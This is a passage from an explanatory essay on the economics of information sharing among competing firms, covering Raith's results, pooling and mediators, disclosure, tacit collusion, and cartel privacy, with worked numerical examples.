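The numerical limits on d and b apply to two firms. Unlike the results for common demand, the signs for independent private costs stay the same if the products are complements, because the formulas for profit and surplus depend only on the squares of d and b.

Buyers gain reliably only when quantity-setting firms share information about demand, but these firms do not want to share it if their products are similar. In the two cases where firms do want to share, buyers usually lose.

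### Raith's explanation

In Raith's model, each firm chooses an action, either a quantity or a price. Its profit depends on that action, on its rivals' actions and on an unknown factor that makes a larger action more or less profitable. *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Currarini and Feri, 2007) explains that, as with the growers' crops, sharing changes a firm's expected profit by a positive constant times the change in the variance of the firm's own action, so a firm gains from sharing if sharing makes it respond more strongly to news.

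Suppose that a grower's cost falls by $1. If it keeps the news secret, its rival's crop stays the same and the grower adds half a crate. If it publishes the news, the rival expects the extra strawberries and plants a quarter of a crate less. The grower then adds another eighth, and so on. Publishing therefore strengthens the grower's total response from half a crate to two thirds.

Publishing news about common demand made a grower respond to it less, because the rival expanded too, but made a pizzeria respond to it more, because the rival also raised its price.

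Publishing a signal can therefore do two things, which Currarini and Feri describe in their survey of Raith's work:

- It can tell rivals more about their own profits, as news about common demand does. This helps the firm that publishes if actions are strategic complements and hurts it if they are strategic substitutes.
- It can tell rivals more about the profits of the firm that publishes, as news about its cost does. In Raith's model, this always helps that firm. If actions are substitutes, the rival does less when the firm does more, which encourages the firm to do more still. If they are complements, the rival also does more, which again encourages the firm to do more.

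### Raith's two propositions

The propositions cover three kinds of information:

- Common value: each firm has a noisy signal of the same unknown quantity.
- Independent values: each firm has its own unknown quantity, and neither these quantities nor the errors in the firms' signals are correlated.
- Perfect signals: each firm knows its own quantity exactly, although the quantities may be correlated across firms.

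The first proposition covers firms that each decide alone whether to publish. Publishing is a dominant strategy when values are independent, when signals are perfect, or when there is a common value and actions are strategic complements. Concealing is a dominant strategy when there is a common value and actions are strategic substitutes.

The second compares an agreement by all n firms to pool their signals with no sharing at all. With independent values or perfect signals, pooling always raises profits. With a common value, the result depends on how strongly firms' actions affect each other. Let μ (mu) measure this, so that μ equals d for the growers and −b for the pizzerias. Pooling then

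- raises profits if μ < 2/(n + 1)
- lowers them if μ > 2/(√n + 1)
- may do either between these limits, depending on the other details of the market.

The limits are 0.67 and 0.83 for two firms, as in the table, and 0.18 and 0.48 for ten. Firms in a larger industry therefore need more distinct products to gain from pooling demand forecasts.

These propositions explain the profit column for three of the four cases. Growers with demand forecasts have a common value and strategic substitutes, so they conceal. Pizzerias with demand forecasts have a common value and strategic complements, so they share. Growers who know their own costs have perfect signals, so they share too. The propositions do not determine the effects on consumer or total surplus, which have to be calculated separately.

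Whether the information is about demand or cost matters less than it seems. Suppose both growers will pay pickers the same, still unknown wage, and each has a noisy forecast of it. The wage is a cost, but it is also a common value, so the growers would conceal their forecasts just as they conceal forecasts of demand. But if each grower knows its own cost exactly, it learns only about its rival from sharing, and sharing raises profit even when the two costs are closely related. With a correlation of 0.8, profit per grower rises from 0.128 to 0.200.

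### Why price-setters with private costs are different

Pizzerias who know their own costs also have perfect signals, so the propositions might seem to imply that they should share. They do not, because the profit function that Currarini and Feri use to state the propositions leaves out something that matters here. A pizzeria's profit is

(its price − its cost) × the number of pizzas it sells

and the number it sells depends on its rival's price. Multiplying this out gives a term, −b × its own cost × the rival's price, which does not appear in their function. It represents the cost of serving the customers that the rival's price sends to the pizzeria. The growers' profits have no such term, because a rival's crop changes the price that a grower receives but not the number of crates that it has to produce.

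The extra term doesn't affect which price is best for the pizzeria, since it doesn't involve the pizzeria's own price. Prices therefore respond to shared information as Raith's model predicts. With b = 0.5, sharing increases the variance of each price from 0.250 to 0.302, which on its own would raise profit by 0.052. But sharing also makes the rival's price rise with the pizzeria's cost, which lowers profit by 0.067 through the extra term and leads to the net loss of 0.014.

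If each pizzeria instead had private information about its own demand, it would gain by sharing it. Its rival would raise prices when the pizzeria was busy and could charge more, so the pizzeria would gain extra customers when they were most profitable. Sakai finds that this kind of sharing raises profits and total surplus but lowers consumer surplus, as when growers share information about their costs.

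Amir, Jin and Troege (2010), in *Robust results on the sharing of firm-specific information*, reached the same conclusions under much weaker assumptions. Their results hold for any distribution of the unknown quantities and signals, for firms that differ from one another, and for any mixture of substitutes, complements and unrelated goods. Firms reveal firm-specific information except when price-setters have private information about costs, and in every case their choice is the one that raises total surplus. When the uncertainty is about common demand, however, growers conceal forecasts that would raise total surplus if shared. A choice that raises total surplus can still hurt buyers, as when two growers share their costs.

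## How the terms of sharing change the results

The results so far apply to firms that commit to sharing information before they receive it, report it truthfully and see whatever their rivals publish. Real arrangements often differ. An association may share information only with its contributors, a firm may look at its own forecast before deciding whether to publish it, and others may have no way to check what it reports.

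### Access only for firms that contribute

Under reciprocal sharing, a grower that hides its forecast can no longer read the other's, which ends the dilemma the strawberry and cherry growers faced. With d and t both 0.5, hiding it would leave a grower with 0.099 instead of 0.107, so both prefer to share. The rule cannot help two growers of identical strawberries, who earn less when they pool their forecasts than when they don't.

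With more than two firms, a firm that leaves the pool competes against rivals that are still sharing information. Kirby proved that if pooling raises every firm's profit, no firm gains by leaving. Firms may also stay in a pool that lowers their profits.

Suppose that ten growers sell identical strawberries, that t = 0.5, and that k of them pool their forecasts. The average of k forecasts has reliability T = kt/(1 + (k − 1)t). Each member's crop moves by C times that average, and each outsider's crop moves by B times its own forecast. Solving the growers' formulas together, as before, gives

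C = T(1 − (10 − k)B)/(k + 1)

B = t(1 − kC)/(2 + (9 − k)t)

A member earns C²/T from its information and an outsider earns B²/t.

| Growers in the pool | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.8 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| 9 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – |

The profits are in thousandths of the variance of θ. An outsider earns more by joining the pool, whatever its size, but each new member lowers the profits of everyone else, inside or outside the pool. If anyone may join, all ten growers end up in the pool, and each earns over a third less from its information than if nobody shared. Consumer surplus rises from 325 to 376.

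*Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (Liu and Rahimian, 2026) shows when the prospect of losing access is enough to keep firms in such a pool, assuming identical products and constant unit costs. The paper's condition implies that forecasts must have a reliability of at least 0.68 with three firms and 0.42 with ten. The minimum falls towards 0.38 as the number of firms grows, because a firm loses more by leaving a larger pool.

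Steeply rising costs can make pooling profitable for a larger group, as they can for two growers. If producing q units costs a multiple of q², Kirby's formula implies that pooling raises profits if that multiple exceeds

½ × (√(n(1 + (n − 1)t)) − 1)

For t = 0.5, the minimum steepness of costs at which firms gain from pooling rises from 0.37 with two growers to 3.2 with ten, even though each firm finds it harder to leave in a larger industry.

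In Kirby's model, buyers gain from pooled demand forecasts however steeply producers' costs rise with output. Kirby suggests this may be why government agencies often publish industry statistics, imposing an exchange that buyers want but producers would not arrange themselves.

### Blurring the reports

An association could try to reassure its members by making their reports less precise. Liu and Rahimian study a platform that adds random noise to each firm's forecast, combines the noisy forecasts into one estimate of demand, and gives that estimate only to contributors. The noise makes a firm's report less useful to its rivals, but it also makes the estimate the firm receives less useful. Liu and Rahimian prove that when two firms set quantities and sell identical products, they will not share, however much noise the platform adds.

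The outcome can change if the platform also gives its members a forecast of its own. In the example of two growers with t = 0.5, the model implies that the growers will share unblurred forecasts once the reliability of the platform's forecast reaches about 0.16. A grower that stayed out would leave its rival with an extra forecast.

If the platform's forecast is weaker than that, adding noise can still make joining worthwhile. Suppose the forecast's reliability is 0.09. A grower whose rival has joined earns 0.078 by staying out, 0.075 by joining without noise, and 0.081 by joining with very heavy noise. But with that much noise, the platform's estimate contains almost no information from the growers, so they join for the platform's own forecast and exchange very little. Liu and Rahimian's result covers every noise level above some threshold, so it shows that firms will join but not that they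 will learn much from each other.

Noise also reduces total surplus. Liu and Rahimian conclude that the noise needed to attract every firm can leave total surplus lower than if nobody shared. But their formula assumes that each firm's output depends only on the platform's estimate, although members still know their own forecasts without the added noise. If the growers in the example use both, total surplus falls from 0.301 with sharing and no noise to 0.286 with very heavy noise, which is still above the 0.280 with no platform.

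### Groups that leave others out

In the table of ten growers, two who share only with each other earn 12.0 each, slightly more than the 11.8 they would earn if nobody shared. If they were the only two growers in the market, sharing would lower their profits. Currarini and Feri explain the difference. When two firms exchange forecasts, each also gets a better idea of what firms outside the exchange have seen and how much they will produce, while those firms learn nothing in return. This advantage grows with the number of outsiders.

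Admitting a third grower would lower the two growers' profits from 12.0 to 11.5, so they would prefer to keep it out, but the third grower would gain by joining. The outcome therefore depends on whether members can refuse applicants, as they can in a closed group such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI labs.

In an example from Currarini and Feri's survey, four firms sell identical products and choose how much to produce. If the correlation between their signals is above 0.75, at least two of them will want to start sharing. If it is above 0.71, three firms can form a stable group that refuses the fourth, because they can already infer enough of the fourth's information from their own signals. Sharing among all four can also last, in that no firm gains by ending its exchange with a single partner. But a firm may gain by ending all its exchanges at once, unless the signals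 are closely correlated.

Three firms may be too few for this. Malueg and Tsutsui, whose work the survey also describes, found that with three firms, two may form a lasting group if their products differ, but no firm shares if the products are identical.

Firms may also choose not to share. *Supply Chain Information Sharing among Competitors* (Çelik, Çavdar and Pazour, 2026) studies firms that differ in their costs and in how likely they are to notice a sudden rise in demand. When two firms differ only in cost, the high-cost firm is more likely to refuse, because its rival can expand more cheaply in response to news of higher demand. When they differ only in information, the better-informed firm is more likely to refuse. In simulations with three firms that all served the same four markets, the better-informed firm never joined, and the other two usually shared with each other. The better-informed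 firm joined more often when the firms had fewer markets in common.

### Deciding after the news arrives

A firm that has made no commitment can look at its news and then decide whether to publish it. If it can prove what it publishes, rivals can also draw conclusions when it publishes nothing.

Suppose a grower's cost is equally likely to be $18, $30 or $42 a crate, and the grower can prove it by showing its wage contracts. A rival that hears nothing might begin by assuming the average, $30. A grower whose cost is $18 does better by proving it, because the rival will then plant less. The rival therefore takes silence to mean a cost of $30 or $42, and assumes $36. This gives a grower whose cost is $30 a reason to prove it too, so the rival concludes that a grower who stays silent has a cost of $42.

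Economists call this process unravelling. Currarini and Feri's survey credits the argument to Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) and describes it for costs. The same reasoning should apply whenever a firm always wants to push its rival's beliefs in one direction:

- A grower wants its rival to expect weak demand, so it publishes low forecasts, and silence suggests a high one.
- A pizzeria wants its rival to charge more, so it publishes evidence of strong demand or of high costs, and silence suggests the opposite.

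If so, firms reveal provable facts in all four basic cases, including the two in which they would have committed to concealing them. With the earlier figures, each grower loses 0.006 because it cannot credibly stay silent about demand, and each pizzeria loses 0.014 because it cannot credibly stay silent about its cost. The growers' customers gain from the disclosure, while the pizzerias' customers lose.

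Unravelling can stop if a silent firm might have nothing to report, a possibility that the survey credits to Jansen (2005). Suppose each grower has only an even chance of learning its cost in time. Growers who know that their cost is $18 or $30 still prove it. A silent grower either knows that its cost is $42 or does not know its cost and expects it to be $30. The rival's best guess of a silent grower's cost is therefore $33, so a grower who knows that its cost is $42 gains by staying silent. The same ambiguity would protect an AI lab that withheld a warning, because others could not tell whether it had one to give.

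Firms can also reveal information through their prices. *Information Acquisition, signaling and learning in duopoly* (Jeitschko, Liu and Wang, 2018) models two firms that set prices twice. Each tries to infer its rival's cost from the rival's first price. Each firm therefore starts with a higher price than it otherwise would, to look like a high-cost firm and encourage its rival to charge more later. The rival expects this, so the attempt fails, but customers still pay the higher price.

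If a trade association will publish the firms' cost information after they set their first prices, this motive disappears. First-period prices fall and firms invest more in learning their costs. Consumer surplus and total surplus rise, whereas both fell when the pizzerias shared their costs before setting prices once. Profits rise only if costs are very uncertain. The comparison with the pizzerias is not exact, because these firms exchange information only after competing once and also choose how much to learn.

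### When nobody can check the reports

Kirby defends the assumption that firms report truthfully by arguing that they may be able to check each other's reports and that a single firm has little influence on an industry-wide average. In a small industry, though, one firm's report can greatly affect that average.

Suppose the two growers with costs of $18 or $42 have agreed to share their costs, and one whose cost is $42 claims that it is $18. If the rival believes this, it plants 34 crates instead of 42 when its own cost is low, and 18 instead of 26 when it is high. The lie then raises the lying grower's average profit from $500 to $692. Since every high-cost grower would tell the same lie, the rival has no reason to believe the claim. Ziv (1993) observed that unverifiable public announcements of costs convey nothing in a market like this, even though both growers would gain from an honest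 exchange.

Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, ask whether a mediator could solve this problem for firms that set prices. Each firm reports privately to the mediator, who then recommends a price that the firm can follow or ignore. They prove that if firms have private information about their costs, no such scheme can convey any information, whatever the distribution of costs.

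The reason is that honest reporting conflicts with sensible pricing. A high-cost pizzeria charges more, so if the mediator's advice carries any information, the rival's price must tend to be higher when the pizzeria reports a high cost. But a low-cost pizzeria benefits most from a high rival price, because it earns more on each customer it gains from the rival. It would therefore report a high cost too.

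Private information about a firm's own demand does not create this conflict. A busy pizzeria charges more and benefits more from a high rival price. Quiet pizzerias are still tempted to claim they are busy, so the mediator has to reward them for honesty. Dai and Merotto's scheme rewards them with information. If every firm reports low demand, the mediator sometimes tells them so, which helps each of them choose a price. A firm that reports high demand gets higher prices from its rivals but learns nothing about their demand.

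This works only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Suppose a pizzeria sells D − its own price + 0.5 × the rival's price, where D varies independently for each pizzeria and averages 15. If pizzas cost nothing to make, D must be able to fall below 3 for this to work.

Dai and Merotto cite Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), who found conditions under which a mediator can also get two quantity-setting firms to reveal something about their costs.

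Dai and Merotto also compare these schemes with one in which firms commit in advance to giving the mediator access to their data. Whenever sharing can raise the firms' joint profits, the most they can earn is lower if the mediator has to induce them to report honestly than if they make this commitment. In some cases, the need to induce honest reports removes the whole gain. For example, better ingredients may raise both a pizzeria's costs and what its customers will pay. Two pizzerias may then gain if they commit to sharing information about their quality before they learn it, yet be unable to report it credibly afterwards.

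They also find that honest reporting becomes harder to sustain when the mediator serves fewer firms, because the mediator then has less information to offer as a reward. This is the opposite of what happened among the ten growers, where only a small group could gain from sharing. The growers reported truthfully and set quantities, so their only concern was how rivals would respond.

### Alarms instead of forecasts

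In the usual models, a signal is a forecast that may be too high or too low. In the model of Çelik and colleagues, a signal is more like an alarm. When demand jumps, each firm notices with probability p, and there are no false alarms.

Alarms gain more from pooling than forecasts do. Two forecasts with a reliability of 0.5 have a combined reliability of 0.67, but two independent alarms that each catch half of all jumps will together catch three quarters. Suppose that jumps are rare and that two growers sell identical strawberries at constant cost. A grower that privately notices a jump of size D increases its crop by D/(2 + p), and growers who share their alarms each increase their crops by D/3. In units of the probability of a jump times D², each grower's profit from information is

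- p/(2 + p)² if they conceal their alarms
- p(2 − p)/9 if they share them.

Alarms with p = 0.5 are worth 0.080 when concealed and 0.083 when shared. Forecasts with t = 0.5 are also worth 0.080 when concealed, but 0.074 when shared. Sharing alarms raises their value whenever p is between about 0.30 and 1. Çelik and colleagues derive a condition for firms with rising costs, and as those costs flatten out, it gives the same lower limit.

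This is one of several exceptions to the rule that quantity-setting firms with identical products lose by pooling information about demand. Besides the case of an uncertain slope, Malueg and Tsutsui found another by assuming a different distribution of demand.

### Prices that cannot fall below zero

The usual models also allow negative prices, which would mean that strawberry growers who planted too much had to pay people to take the fruit. In 1998, Malueg and Tsutsui ruled out negative prices in a model of two firms that choose quantities. In their numerical examples, sharing could raise profits and lower total surplus, the reverse of the usual result for identical products.

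Lagerlöf (2006), in *Insisting on a Non-Negative Price*, found the reason by making a simpler comparison, between markets where every firm knows demand and markets where none does. Suppose the price of a crate is either 80 − Q or 160 − Q dollars, with equal chances, but never less than zero. Each crate costs $2 to grow.

| | Growers do not know demand | Growers know demand |
|---|---|---|
| Crop per grower, weak demand | 52 | 26 |
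| Crop per grower, strong demand | 52 | 52.7 |
| Average profit per grower | $1,352 | $1,725 |
| Average consumer surplus | $4,304 | $3,450 |
| Average total surplus | $7,008 | $6,900 |

Growers who don't know demand plant almost as much as they would if they knew it was strong. If demand turns out to be weak, the price falls to zero and they lose only what they spent on growing, so they have little reason to plant less. Lagerlöf calls this the boldness effect. Buyers benefit from the large crops. When growers learn demand in advance, they plant less in weak years, and buyers lose more than growers gain.

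The effect is strongest when production is cheap, and it disappears as the number of firms becomes very large. It also requires large swings in demand, which in this example varies by $40 either way. If demand varied by $20, as in the earlier example of the growers, the price would never reach zero and the usual results would hold. If it varied by $33, there would be two equilibria, one where each grower produces about 39 crates and one where each produces about 50, and the effect of better information would depend on which one the growers had reached.

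Lagerlöf expects, but does not prove, that price-setting firms would show the opposite pattern when sales cannot be negative. Uninformed firms would set high prices, so information could raise total surplus.

### Which results survive

The results for firm-specific information depend least on statistical assumptions. Amir and colleagues established them for any distribution of the unknown quantities. Each grower with private costs knew its own cost, so its crop depended only on the costs it knew and the average of those it didn't. A grower with a demand forecast must also infer what its rival has seen, and that inference depends on the distribution. However, the generality that Amir and colleagues claim does not extend to curved demand, and Lagerlöf expects a price floor to matter for private costs too.

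The same results may not hold if firms can lie. Quantity-setting firms want to share information about their costs, but sharing it is of little use if none of them can prove that what it reports is true.

| Result when firms commit in advance and report truthfully | Changes that leave it standing | Changes that can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity-setters with identical products lose by pooling demand information | More firms | Steeply rising costs; alarms instead of forecasts; sharing only within a small group; prices that cannot fall below zero |
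| These firms conceal demand information | Blurred reports, if there are two firms and the platform has no forecast of its own | Loss of access to a large pool; provable forecasts without a commitment |
| Buyers gain if these firms pool demand information | More firms; steeply rising costs | Large swings in demand with prices that cannot fall below zero |
| Quantity-setters reveal their private costs | Any distribution of costs; provable costs without a commitment | Costs that nobody can verify |
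| Price-setters conceal their private costs | Any distribution of costs; costs that nobody can verify | Provable costs without a commitment |
| Buyers lose if price-setters share private costs | Any distribution of costs | An exchange that stops firms from raising early prices to look like high-cost firms |

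## Repeated competition: when shared information supports collusion

In almost all the models so far, firms compete only once. Real rivals usually compete month after month, and each can set its price in response to what the others did before. They can therefore collude, keeping prices above the competitive level because each expects the others to punish it for undercutting. They may agree to do this explicitly, as a cartel does, or reach the same outcome without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. Either way, firms must notice undercutting to punish it, and shared information can help them notice.

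### A simple repeated game

Suppose two mills sell identical flour to the same bakeries. At the price they want to maintain, each makes a profit of $50,000 a month. Either mill could charge slightly less, take all the sales, and make about $100,000 for one month. The other would then permanently cut its price to cost, and neither would make a profit after that.

Let δ (delta) be the value today of a dollar that arrives next month. It is below 1 because of interest and because the market may not last. A mill that keeps to the high price earns

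50,000 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 50,000/(1 − δ)

A mill that undercuts earns 100,000 once, so collusion holds if δ is at least 1/2. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) show that the threshold in this game rises to 1 − 1/n with n firms, because each firm has a smaller share of the profit to lose and more of its rivals' sales to gain.

Now suppose that the mills give discounts secretly and that a discount takes L months to come to light. An undercutting mill earns the whole profit for L months instead of one, and the condition becomes

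δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two mills can sustain collusion only if δ is at least 0.50 when detection takes one month, 0.79 when it takes three and 0.94 when it takes twelve. If the mills showed each other their invoices every month, the threshold would be 0.50.

Quick detection matters less when there are only a few firms and they expect to stay in business for a long time. If interest is 10% a year and the market is certain to last, two mills could collude even if undercutting took seven years to detect. Ten mills would need to detect it within about 13 months, and twenty within about six months.

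### Telling a secret discount from a slow month

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats collusion as a problem of information. If each customer who gets a secret discount has a 1% chance of revealing it to a rival, a discount to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being discovered. Firms that cheat therefore do so mainly with a few large buyers. Rivals must then infer the discount from the customers they lose, which is difficult because they also lose some by chance. Stigler argued that a cartel that detects cheating slowly or incompletely has to keep its price close to the competitive level, so that firms gain little by undercutting it. Fixing each firm's market share works better, but only if the firms can inspect each other's output.

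*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that set quantities and see only the market price, not each other's output or the strength of demand. The price may be low because a rival has produced too much or because demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to competitive quantities for a fixed period before colluding again.

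In equilibrium no firm overproduces, so weak demand is the only cause of these price wars, and every firm knows this. The firms fight them anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each could overproduce without being punished.

To see what better information would change, suppose that in one month out of ten the bakeries use up old stock and buy no flour. A mill that sells nothing cannot tell whether the month was slow or the other mill undercut it, so after a month without sales, both cut prices to cost for a while. If δ = 0.9, a one-month price war would cost a mill about $37,000 in future profit, less than the $50,000 it gains by undercutting. A two-month war would cost about $66,000, enough to deter undercutting. The mills then spend a sixth of their time in price wars even though neither ever cheats.

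If they exchanged accurate sales figures, each could see that the other had sold nothing either, and the price wars would stop. The value today of each mill's expected profits would rise from $384,000 to $450,000, and the bakeries would lose their months of cheap flour. Exchanging the figures also allows less patient firms to collude:

| Share of slow months | Lowest δ if each mill sees only its own sales | Lowest δ if both see both mills' sales |
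|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 50% | Collusion fails at any δ | 0.67 |

Green and Porter's model applies only to industries where conditions are stable, firms choose only how much to produce, and firms share all information except their own output. The data firms use to monitor each other must also be imperfect, since with exact data there would be no price wars. In Green and Porter's example, a trade association sends its members price data every week. If the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the level that triggers a price war, and each war lasts ten weeks, there would be about one war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

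In this model, the price wars sustain the cartel. Economists had often read price wars as signs that a cartel was breaking down, and some concluded that the authorities did not need to intervene.

### What the firms exchange

Figures on past sales and prices help firms detect undercutting, and recent figures help most. If an association publishes its data six months late, the delay adds six months to L.

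The two mills could also tell each other what they intend to charge, which would help them settle on a price. When δ is above 1/2, they can sustain any price between cost and the monopoly price, and as Ivaldi and colleagues point out, theory does little to predict which outcome firms will reach. Real cartels use both kinds of exchange. The Swedish Competition Authority's *The Pros and Cons of Information Sharing* (2006) includes a study by Levenstein and Suslow of 41 international cartels that the EU fined. In many of them, senior managers met occasionally to divide the profits and build trust, while junior staff met more often to check sales figures.

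Facts about the market can also help firms monitor each other. If an independent statistician told the mills each month whether the bakeries had bought any flour, a mill without sales would know whether its rival had undercut it. Shared forecasts can help firms agree on a price in the first place. Clarke notes that a cartel would struggle to set output if some members expected demand to fall by 5% and others expected it to rise by 20%.

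Whether customers see the data also matters. Møllgaard and Overgaard, in the Swedish volume, explain that customers who can compare prices easily are quicker to switch. This makes undercutting more tempting but also makes competition harsher if collusion fails, so the overall effect on collusion is uncertain. Publicity can even help a cartel. Stigler observed that when a government opens sealed bids in public, bidders cannot secretly undercut each other.

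Vives, in the same volume, ranks exchanges by the risk of collusion:

- High risk: private communication about future plans, and individual firms' prices and quantities.
- Medium risk: individual firms' data on costs and demand.
- Low risk: aggregate data.

Vives was writing about ordinary industries. By extension, an AI lab that privately told its rivals when it planned to release a model would create more risk of collusion than one that reported a past accident.

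The low rating for aggregates is open to dispute. With only two firms, each can subtract its own sales from the total to find the other's. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) mentions that Japan's competition authority refused to allow even aggregate figures in the titanium sponge industry for this reason. Awaya and Krishna also show that publishing total sales can make nearly perfect collusion possible in markets where collusion would otherwise be difficult. The usual argument for allowing totals when there are more firms is that they do not identify the firm that cut its price. But a total can be enough, partly because a firm whose sales fall while the industry's do not can infer that someone has undercut it. It doesn't need to know who, because a price war punishes every firm.

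### Is sharing evidence of collusion?

If firms would lose by sharing information when they compete, then sharing it suggests that they are not competing. Clarke used this argument to conclude that quantity-setting firms that pool demand information are probably colluding, and thought that authorities could even treat pooling through trade associations as "prima facie evidence" of illegal cooperation.

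The strawberry growers show how strong this argument can be. In the example with average demand of 120, each grower loses $2.40 by pooling forecasts if they keep competing. If they pool forecasts and also restrict output as a monopolist would, each gains about $200. An exchange that makes sense only as a step towards collusion would deserve suspicion.

Even an innocent exchange might be too risky to allow. Pooling raises total surplus by about $6.50 if the growers keep competing, but lowers it by about $1,010 if it leads them to collude. So pooling would lower total surplus on average if it raised the chance of full collusion by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Clarke described this as a dilemma for the authorities, who may do best to ban the exchange if they cannot prevent collusion.

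However, the argument from incentives fails in many markets, because independent firms often gain by sharing, as the pizzerias did with demand forecasts and the growers did with private costs. Vives therefore rejects inferring collusion from sharing. To make that inference, an investigator would have to know what the firms compete on, what they are uncertain about, how similar their products are, how steeply their costs rise and whether all of them share. Even when firms have an independent reason to share, the exchange can still harm buyers, as it does among the pizzerias.

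Even among growers of identical strawberries, the evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the loss from pooling information is so small that the growers might accept it for a minor benefit the model leaves out, such as knowing how many crates to order.

A grower who only wants to forecast demand needs the average of everyone's forecasts, weighted by their quality, and has no use for a list of what each rival charged each customer. Exchanging such lists is therefore harder to explain without collusion than exchanging forecasts.

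### When a cartel does better with less information

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members could learn. At meetings of the Italian part of a cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial material, members passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales. Everyone saw the total, but nobody saw anyone else's figure. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, set out to explain such behaviour. They identify three effects of giving cartel members more information:

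- It helps them detect cheating.
- It helps them match the collusive price to market conditions.
- It helps a member that wants to cheat choose when and how to do it.

The last effect makes collusion harder, and it can outweigh the others when cartel members agree to sell only in their own territories.

Suppose each mill now has its own town. The bakeries in each town buy 100 sacks a month and will pay up to $8 a sack when demand is weak or $12 when it is strong. Weak and strong demand are equally likely, and demand varies independently between the towns and from month to month. A sack costs $4 to produce and another $2 to deliver to the other town. If each mill stays in its own town and charges the most its bakeries will pay, it earns $600 a month on average. If the arrangement breaks down, each mill has to charge $6 to keep the other out, and earns $200 a month.

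A mill that knows demand only in its own town can invade the other town by charging just under $8, which earns about $200, or just under $12, which earns about $600 half the time and nothing otherwise. The higher price is the better choice because it earns about $300 on average. If the mills share their demand information, a mill can wait until demand in the other town is strong and then earn about $600. With or without sharing, the punishment is a loss of $400 a month from the next month onwards. Sharing therefore raises the lowest δ at which the mills stay out of each other's towns from 0.43 to 0.60.

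The example satisfies the main conditions of Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem. A mill always notices when its rival enters its town, so it doesn't need shared data to detect cheating, and it can set its own price without knowing about demand elsewhere. The theorem also requires firms to know each other's costs, although Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a similar result for firms that cannot observe rivals' costs at all and never price below their own costs. Under these conditions, more precise information about rivals never makes the division of the market easier to sustain and can make it harder.

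The cartel may do best with an intermediate amount of information if firms sometimes fail to notice an invasion, or if news from other territories helps a firm set its own price. The result also does not carry over to the markets in the earlier sections. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that, in other work with linear demand, they found that full transparency is best for collusion when firms repeatedly set quantities or set prices for differentiated products. Growers and pizzerias who wanted to collude would therefore still benefit from seeing what their rivals did.

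The evidence from real cartels fits the theory but is limited. A European cartel in copper plumbing tubes first circulated figures for each firm and later only totals, and its members protected each other's home markets. In the cases that Sugaya and Wolitzky reviewed, three of the four cartels that relied heavily on coarse data also divided the market by territory or customer, compared with ten of the other 20, but the difference is not statistically significant. Sugaya and Wolitzky also acknowledge a simpler explanation for the use of coarse data, that firms may report more willingly if rivals cannot see their individual figures.

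*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) studies a bid-rigging cartel that kept the winning bid secret from the members who had agreed to lose, so a member that wanted to cheat could not be sure of bidding low enough to win.

An intermediary can also choose which facts to reveal. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (2026), an algorithm observes demand for a group of firms that sell identical products. Firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high, so the profit-maximising algorithm reports the exact level of demand when it is low, but above a certain level reports only that it is high. At every level of demand, customers pay at least as much as they would if the firms knew demand exactly, and sometimes more.

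These results also weaken the opposite inference, which Clarke drew, that the absence of information pooling is fairly good evidence that something is preventing collusion. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms accused of price-fixing defend themselves in a similar way, by saying that they did not share much information. But a cartel that has divided up its market may not need to share much.

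## Laboratory experiments and market data

Economists have tested parts of this theory in laboratories and in real markets. In the laboratory, students play the firms and earn money according to their profits. The experimenter sets demand, costs and what each firm knows, so researchers can derive an exact prediction from the theory. In real markets, researchers can rarely see what each firm knew, so they study what happened to prices after the available information changed, such as when a government began to publish prices.

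### Promising to share before the news arrives

Cason (1994), in *The Impact of Information Sharing Opportunities on Market Outcomes*, ran a close test of the two-stage game. In 15 sessions, students acting as firms set prices in pairs. Both firms decided whether to share their information before receiving it. One firm then learned the unknown quantity exactly, while its rival received less accurate information. Each student faced a new rival every period, which made it hard to establish collusion.

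The unknown quantity was either demand or a cost common to both firms, and the products were either substitutes or complements. The pizzeria formulas show the incentive in each case. The table gives the informed firm's earnings from its information, in units of the variance of the unknown quantity, with b at 0.5 for substitutes and −0.5 for complements. It assumes that the rival knows only what the firm tells it.

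| Unknown quantity | Products | Profit if kept secret | Profit if shared | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Substitutes | 0.25 | 0.44 | Share |
| Demand | Complements | 0.25 | 0.16 | Conceal |
| Common cost | Substitutes | 0.25 | 0.11 | Conceal |
| Common cost | Complements | 0.25 | 0.36 | Share |

A rival that learns the common cost has risen will raise its own price. If the products are substitutes, this sends the informed firm extra customers when it earns least from each of them. If they are complements, the informed firm loses customers when losing them does less harm.

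Cason did not expect undergraduates, or real managers, to work this out in advance, so the experiment tested whether subjects would learn to behave as the theory predicts. Simple trial-and-error rules did lead them to the right decision about sharing. Average prices were close to the competitive prediction except in the version of the game with uncertain costs and complements, where pairs that shared information set collusive prices. Firms that sell complements raise their joint profit by charging less, so in theory this kind of collusion benefits buyers.

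### Deciding after the news arrives

Other experiments let firms see their information before deciding whether to share it. In *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition* (Ackert, Church and Sankar, 1998), 96 students played a quantity-setting game in pairs. One student in each pair, the manager, had a 70%, 90% or 100% chance of learning the unit cost of production, depending on the session. A manager who learned the cost could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The price was 20 francs minus total output, the unit cost was 2, 4 or 6 francs, and each franc was worth 6.25 cents.

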